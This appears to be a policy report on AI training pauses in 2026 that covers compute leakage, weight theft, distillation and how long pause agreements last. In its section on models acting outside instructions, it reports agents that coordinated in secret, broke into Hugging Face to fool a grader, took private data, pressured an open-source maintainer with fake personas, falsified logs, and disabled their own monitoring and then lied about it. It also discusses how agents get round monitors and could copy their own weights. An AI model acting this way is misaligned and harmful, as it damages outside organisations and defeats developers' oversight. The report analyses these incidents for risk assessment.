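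OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October after an 11-day halt, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that the limit on tool use had applied to OpenAI's own work and that customers kept their tools, though the company has not said so explicitly.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the public did not hear about the restart until 23 October. For about three weeks before then, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its most capable models were still idle.

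OpenAI also ran AI agents during the halt to test its defences. It told teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more difficult route may exist. It did not say which models it used, so it is unclear whether it made an exception for the most capable ones.

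Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

### Anthropic's partial halts

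On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rule for scoring the result. Both statements can be true, since a company can suspend some tasks without suspending a model. But someone who read only the first would probably have thought that training was continuing as usual.

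Anthropic has not said how much training it stopped. It wrote that "the majority" of reinforcement learning had resumed, so the halt seems to have been substantial. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the halt to OpenAI's two-week pause but suggests it was smaller.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that employees had to stop using agents. The company extended its monitoring, which reviews sessions after they finish, to most internal use of frontier agents. At the end of August, it was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

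An earlier measure, which Anthropic did not call a pause, may have slowed capabilities research at least as much. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards.

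### How much the models did on their own

Internal models became much more autonomous over the same months. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" less than 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic also reported roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform.

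These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Any doubts about whether Claude can be trusted to do research also apply to its ratings. The figures compare only two months, so they don't show whether the share dipped during the April freeze or the summer pauses. They do suggest that internal autonomy grew overall during the half-year despite these measures.

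OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

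That figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If agents succeeded at 60 percent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 percent without help. OpenAI's figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, because OpenAI's counts interventions in individual tasks and Anthropic's is a share of all research work.

### Withheld from customers, used by staff

Withholding a finished model can increase its use inside the company, because staff can run more copies of it on the chips that customers would have used. They have a strong reason to do so if the model is the best researcher or programmer available to them.

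Customers and independent researchers quickly start finding faults in a released model, but they can't examine a withheld one. Its faults become public only if the company discloses them or they affect someone outside the company. OpenAI, for example, chose when to describe the failures of its long-horizon model and how much to say.

Internal users may also work with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's generally released models come with classifiers, programs that detect and block prohibited cyber activity as it happens. The company reduces these safeguards for evaluators so they can measure what a model can do. A model inside the company may also run close to training code, other models and the weights.

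A withheld release should still count as a reduction in the background hazard *w* if the main worry is terrorists. It should count as a smaller reduction if the main worry is losing control of a model, or as an increase if staff respond by giving the model more work and wider permissions.

### How a training pause leaks

AI research involves coming up with ideas, writing code, running small experiments and then using the results in a large training run. Halting large runs directly stops only the last step. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its summer pause "did not halt all research". If internal models keep writing code and testing ideas during a pause, the next large run starts with better methods, which makes up some of the lost time.

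A rough calculation, original to this report, gives a sense of the size of the leak. Suppose that research continues at a fraction *c* of its usual pace during a pause of *T* days, and that the company can use everything it has learned as soon as the pause ends. The pause then delays capabilities by only

(1 − *c*) × *T*

days. If *c* is 0.8, a two-week pause buys 2.8 days. If the chips freed by the pause speed up the small experiments enough to bring *c* to 1, it buys nothing. This overstates the leak where researchers can learn something only from a large run.

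Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets progress back by two or three days. That corresponds to a *c* of about 0.93 to 0.95, meaning that 93 to 95% of normal progress continued. The share was probably lower during OpenAI's summer pause, because it also restricted the tools that models need to run experiments.

The September halt went further by taking tools away from the most capable models, though weaker models could presumably still run experiments. If that cut research to half its usual pace (*c* = 0.5), the 11-day halt delayed research by about 5.5 days, roughly twice the delay from two weeks with *c* at 0.8. Neither value of *c* was measured.

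Limits on internal use matter more as models take over more of the research. A company whose models lead a quarter of the work loses much more by switching them off than one whose models lead 1 percent. If it leaves them running, though, more research continues during the pause than would have when models did less of the work.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from public records requests. These developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

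The law requires assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without saying how many agents it runs, how much of its research they lead or when it paused. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called on California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well. Both the Hugging Face attack and the September incident began at those stages.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

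The companies have policies of their own. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and the one from August describes how the company monitors internal coding agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's safeguards for internal deployment and also covers incident disclosure. But a company can withdraw a voluntary policy. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February 2026.

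### Whether safety research needs internal use

Companies can reply that stopping internal use would also stop much of the work that makes models safer. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI's tests had missed failures that appeared once employees used the long-horizon model for real work. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. AI agents found the flaws in OpenAI's research environments in September. If companies had stopped all internal use, the safety learning rate *m* would have been lower.

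With *m* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.5 as before, a month of research during a pause lowers the later hazard by 2.5 percentage points. If a complete ban on internal use halved *m*, a month of research would lower it by only 1.25 points. Leaving aside the benefit of a pause that leaks less, the ban would be worthwhile only if it lowered *w* by more than 1.25 percentage points a month.

A narrower restriction would reduce learning much less. If a company allowed only the internal use that safety research needs and lost a tenth of its learning, lowering *w* by 0.25 points would make up for the loss. OpenAI's explanation supports this kind of limit, because the company says it caught the long-horizon model's failures by limiting and monitoring access. That is a reason to let a small group use a new model under close observation, but it does little to justify having thousands of agents do ordinary research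 and product work during a pause.

Some valuable safety research needs no real tools. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a high score, then tested it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, but another AI model made up the result of every command, so no real system was at risk. Simulation can't replace all real use, since neither company's tests predicted how its models would behave outside the tests.

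The AI Futures Project warned that auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. The same problem applies here, because a better coding agent can both repair a sandbox and speed up the next training run. Neither company has published how much of its internal use during the pauses was for safety research, so outsiders can't judge how far the need for that research explains what the companies kept running.

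## Models that acted outside their instructions

By autumn 2026, AI models had broken into several organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. Most of the known cases happened while a company was testing or training a model. None caused irreversible harm, so they don't give a value for *w*, but they are the best evidence on how existing models behave when their instructions get in the way of a task.

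### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI described what happened next in its *Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts.

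Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. On 8 July, one of them started a message board there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

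About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

A small minority of the agents that OpenAI had started used the board. If there were 20,000 agents in total, for example, 6 percent used it. But once the attack was under way on 11 July, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it.

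The agents seem to have wanted a passing grade. They had already worked out the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, so they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. The grader they were trying to fool did not exist, and OpenAI was not checking how agents had obtained their answers, so they could have just submitted them.

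In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

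### How OpenAI found and contained it

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and reported the case to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. By then, agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days. Investigators found stolen Hugging Face login details the next day, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

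OpenAI stopped the test, cut most of the research system's connections to the internet and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents first left each other notes in May, during ordinary training tasks that they could not complete because a file was missing. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call decided that the run did not need to stop. A week later, agents overloaded the server and it crashed. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaw and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. Its incident managers had not understood what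 the first incident meant.

OpenAI could still switch everything off once it understood the problem, but given the delays, it is unclear how long a more dangerous group of agents could operate before anyone noticed.

### Other incidents

Anthropic's Claude models also escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, and one of Google's Gemini models reached real systems, according to *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5, one of the Claude models involved, ran on 15 systems. Meta's agents also reached an outside organisation, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026).

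The cases in the next table come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026).

| When | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Unconfirmed, possibly OpenAI's | Agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada and apparently failed. |
| June | A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | It found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for a task. |
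| June | An OpenAI model | Asked to look up public information, it altered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. |
| June | An internal OpenAI model | A government website blocked its request, so it got around the controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. |
| July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | While inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. |

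OpenAI rated the two data downloads as critical. It did not discover three of the four cases it published that week until August or September. By then its public list had 19 incidents, but the real number could be far higher. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it was spending $500,000 a day searching its records for more, according to Cross. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may be trivial.

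### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the network. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools.

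In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

The 21 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. A single agent also took most of the actions during one long effort.

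That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but wrote that in several cases the attempt had only narrowly failed.

The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. As at OpenAI, general security monitoring picked up the problem, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

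AISI's instructions were partly to blame. They named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what agents could do on the internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its own account. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Other agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly but still broke the limits.

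AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that, without being asked, Astra successfully attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What was switched off

In the Hugging Face case and both AISI tests, the testers had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's agents, unlike those its customers use, also lacked the usual standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

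OpenAI later tested these protections. In early experiments, agents taking ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they had the standard instructions and software that customers use. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts that OpenAI gave it.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents, because customers use these models so much. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 1 of every 100 test runs, and the protections reduce this to 1 in 10,000. A million similar tasks would still produce about 100 attacks. Most everyday tasks give an agent far less reason to hack anything, so the true number should be lower, but nobody outside the companies can say how much lower.

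Tests and internal research often run without these protections. Both the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident began in tests meant to make AI safer. A company that paused work on stronger models and spent the time testing its existing ones would therefore keep risking similar incidents unless it also improved its containment.

### Goals against instructions, or habits from training

People who find these incidents alarming emphasise that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found many agents that wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and none that concluded it was part of the task. Only three to six agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered telling a human, and none of them did so. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent only wanted a good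 grade for itself.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic's review of the AISI incident is consistent with her assessment. The Associated Press reported that it was "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from its attack once it had begun, even after Anthropic told the model it was on the wrong track and dealing with real people.

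Others explain the behavior as habits that training accidentally rewarded and that unusual tests bring out. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its review of past training found several cases in which an agent was rewarded for cheating or tampering with its environment. Such tampering became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

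Financiarul reports a similar explanation from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. If a grader misses cheating and rewards the result, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital case shows how this can happen, because the AI model that graded the answers did not consistently flag the unauthorised download.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

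These explanations are compatible, because training can produce a habit of ignoring limits, and a model with that habit will go against its instructions to pursue its task. Knowing where the behaviour came from may make it easier to fix, but does not make it harmless. The main disagreement is about how often models act this way outside unusual tests, and how far they would go.

Models have acted outside their instructions during routine tasks as well as in artificial hacking tests. The first notes between OpenAI's agents appeared during training on spreadsheets and protein data. In October, two agents doing routine coding work at OpenAI weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Two cases do not show that the behaviour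 is common, especially since OpenAI's agents do an enormous amount of coding.

### Evidence that could settle it

Some of the evidence that would separate the two views already exists:

- **Possible tasks with clear limits.** If the behaviour comes mainly from bad tests, it should almost disappear when the task is solvable and the instructions are explicit. AISI's results are mixed, since some agents misbehaved even when they could have solved the task. But no one had told them to stay off the rest of the internet.
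- **Knowing that the targets are real.** A model that thinks it is in a simulation may mean no harm. AISI could not tell when its agents realised that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was hard to stop even after being told is the best evidence so far that a mistaken belief is not the whole explanation.
- **Origins in training.** The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. If a company stopped rewarding cheating and its models then kept to their limits in unfamiliar situations too, that would strongly support the habit view.
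- **Willingness to do worse.** Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have caused more serious harm. In the transcripts they read, one agent refused to join the attack and another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access because it considered this manipulative. Mythos 5 showed no such restraint in the AISI test.
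- **Hiding from people.** Agents often wrote about fooling automated checks but very rarely about hiding from humans. Regular attempts to deceive their own developers would be much stronger evidence of goals that conflict with human control.

The last point depends on records the agents were trying to falsify. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. This finding seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

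### How the developers rate their models

OpenAI is planning for this danger. *Path to Astra* lists unauthorised action by the model as one of two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm, alongside misuse by criminals. But OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, OpenAI says that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

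This seems to contradict AISI's result, in which Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The tasks may explain the difference, since most coding work gives a model little reason to attack anyone. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave better, a limitation acknowledged in the system card, and this may have affected the results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that outside testers whose results appear in the system card found that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

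Skill could also explain the difference, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol attempts an attack in 50 percent of runs and succeeds in one of every eight attempts, while Astra attempts an attack in 35 percent of runs and succeeds in five of every six. Sol would complete an attack in about 6.3 percent of runs and Astra in about 29.2 percent. Astra would be more dangerous even though it was less inclined to misbehave. So a developer's claim that a new model is better aligned isn't enough to show that it adds less to *w*.

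Anthropic likewise says its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take such destructive actions, according to the Associated Press. But newer models do not always improve in this respect. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, even though it was better at completing tasks. All these ratings compare one model with another and cannot be converted into a monthly probability of catastrophe.

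If companies keep using and testing models of this ability during a pause, more break-ins are likely unless containment improves greatly. Models from at least three companies reached outside systems within a few months, often without their developers noticing for days or weeks. An irreversible catastrophe would require much more, such as agents that kept operating after their developer tried to shut them down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the attack faded when most of them stopped running. This is a reason to put the chance of catastrophe from any one such incident far below the chance of another break-in, but it is weak evidence of what agents with a more ambitious task would do.

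## Theft and copying of model weights

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model running on a thief's chips. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face attack by shutting down its agents and cutting their connections, which it could not have done if they had been running on stolen weights. A thief also has no reason to honour a pause. A rival that obtained the paused company's best model could remove the model's safeguards, train it further and use it to speed up its own AI research.

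RAND, an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why the weights are an attractive target. Building a frontier model takes data, training methods and a huge amount of computing power. Someone who steals the weights needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its basic design, which is harder to keep secret. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model at the time cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

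A pause probably makes a stolen model more useful, because the copy stays at the frontier rather than soon falling behind the victim's newer models, as it would during a race.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
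| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations they give top priority |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

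In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) say that SL5 has to stop an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. They wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

Public evidence puts the leading companies well below it. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The companies do not publish their levels, so this is an informed outsider's estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made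 no public commitment.

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models was meant to protect against theft by criminals, corporate spies and employees, according to extracts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods, which suggests that Anthropic was not promising to stop a state that targeted it specifically. Anthropic expected to need stronger protection against states later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. The extracts predate Anthropic's policy changes of February 2026.

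### What intruders have reached so far

There is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model's secret weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed case up to December 2025, and according to the companies or press accounts, the break-ins reported since then did not reach any weights. RAND counts one, or arguably two, earlier leaks of leading models, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

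The public record may be incomplete because a company might not notice or disclose a theft. Congressman Ro Khanna has asked five American developers for data on every known attempt to access their weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in less than 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). They started from a public developer forum, reached OpenAI's internal code and spent under $3,000 on AI. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) described the attack as part of security testing.

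In October, it emerged that a months-old startup called Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It exploited flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and personnel work, and reached salaries, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach any weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Cathedral sells AI security services, so it has reason to exaggerate the breach, just as Anthropic has reason to play it down. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* quotes a senior US official as saying that if a group of young founders could do this, China might not be far behind.

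The danger from insiders is harder to judge. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations with a device hidden behind a conference-room television. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer said the charge concerns only illegal recording and does not allege that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign state.

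Leaks of code and conversations can also shorten a pause, because they reveal the methods that companies use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, notes that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole 16 months' worth of methods could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. Methods are harder to protect than weights, because a spy can learn a method from a conversation, whereas stealing a frontier model's weights means copying terabytes of data.

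A model might also try to copy its own weights to an outside machine. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat and think most of the defences against states would help, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for it. Such measures may be needed, given that agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model may lack some of the original's abilities, and the rival has to pay for the training.

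In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies had used this kind of copying on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to conceal themselves while collecting the models' outputs.

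The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, claimed that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The committees' Republican chairmen were arguing for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, so their claim deserves some caution.

Mistakes by AI companies can reduce the cost of distillation, even though companies can also take steps to make it harder. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let security researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. Such records are valuable for training because they contain the steps that lead to an answer.

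If a company halts training but keeps selling access to its models, others can still distill those models by training on their answers. Withholding a new model protects it from distillation because outsiders cannot collect its answers.

### How quickly others catch a paused leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes, because less remains to be copied. A rival can therefore take longer to catch a leader that has stopped than the leader's original head start would suggest.

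In the simplest version, the rival catches up after

ln(1 + *u*)/*d*

months, where *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is how many times more progress diffusion gives the rival than its own research does at the moment the leader stops. With *d* at 0.132 and *u* at 3.9, a rival that was six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead and of how long China would need to close it.

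If diffusion is that important, better security gives the leader more time. In Gan's full model, halving the diffusion rate lets the leader pause for up to 15.2 months without losing its lead, rather than 12, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent. He does not include the cost of halving the rate. The same reliance on leaks underlies the claim in *AI 2040*'s roadmap that slowing down early has almost no downside when security is bad.

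Open-weight developers are also close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the developer's own comparison, and results on one kind of task are weak evidence of the overall lag.

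If only the leading closed companies paused and open-weight models were four months behind, anyone could download a model about as good as theirs four months later. It would take longer if open-weight developers relied heavily on distillation, since they would be learning from models that no longer improve. In Gan's simple formula, a rival four months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader only if diffusion supplied 94 percent of the rival's progress. Preventing theft would therefore delay access to models this capable for much longer if open-weight developers also paused.

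### How theft shortens a pause

Suppose that in any given month there is a probability rate *q* of a theft that ends the pause. The pause is still running after *t* months with probability e^(−*qt*), and adding up these probabilities over *T* planned months gives its average length:

(1 − e^(−*qT*))/*q*

The values of *q* in the table are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Monthly theft rate *q* | 12 months planned | 24 months planned | 60 months planned |
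|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 11.3 months | 21.3 months | 45 months |
| 5 percent | 9.0 months | 14.0 months | 19 months |
| 10 percent | 7.0 months | 9.1 months | 10 months |

If the chance of a theft that ends the pause is 5 percent a month, extending the planned pause from one year to two adds only five months to its average length, and the average cannot exceed 20 months however long the planned pause is. A two-year pause would have a 70 percent chance of ending early because of a theft.

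The lost months reduce what researchers can learn. If the safety learning rate *m* is 0.05 and useful research stops when the pause ends, a planned two-year pause removes about 45 percent of the later hazard on average, the same amount as a one-year pause with no risk of theft.

Theft can also raise the later hazard *A*, because a rival with a stolen model may rush to develop the next one. With *A* at 0.5 and a background hazard *w* of 1 percent, the first month of a pause lowers the total hazard by 0.015. If *q* is 5 percent, the risk of theft cancels this gain when a theft would raise *A* by 0.3. This comparison is biased against the pause because it counts the whole risk of theft as an effect of pausing, although thieves could also steal from a company that kept racing.

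The lack of a recorded theft is weak evidence about *q*. Even if the true rate were 5 percent a month, there would be a 22 percent chance of going 30 months without one. But many thefts would not end a pause. A criminal gang could do terrible harm with a stolen model and so raise *w*, but it would probably lack the chips to start a race. A state with large data centres is the thief most likely to end a pause, and the one current security is least able to stop.

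### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

Rival countries that pause together can watch each other for cheating, but Gan finds that this gets harder over time even if both obey. Their models stay the same, but they keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In his example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

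The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side, and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches the cheat in time. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0)

or about 32 percent. Reaching 32 percent within 12 months takes much less monitoring than reaching it within 5.7. Once the required monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement, that country refuses to pay. In Gan's example this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which is 18.9 months into the pause.

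| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
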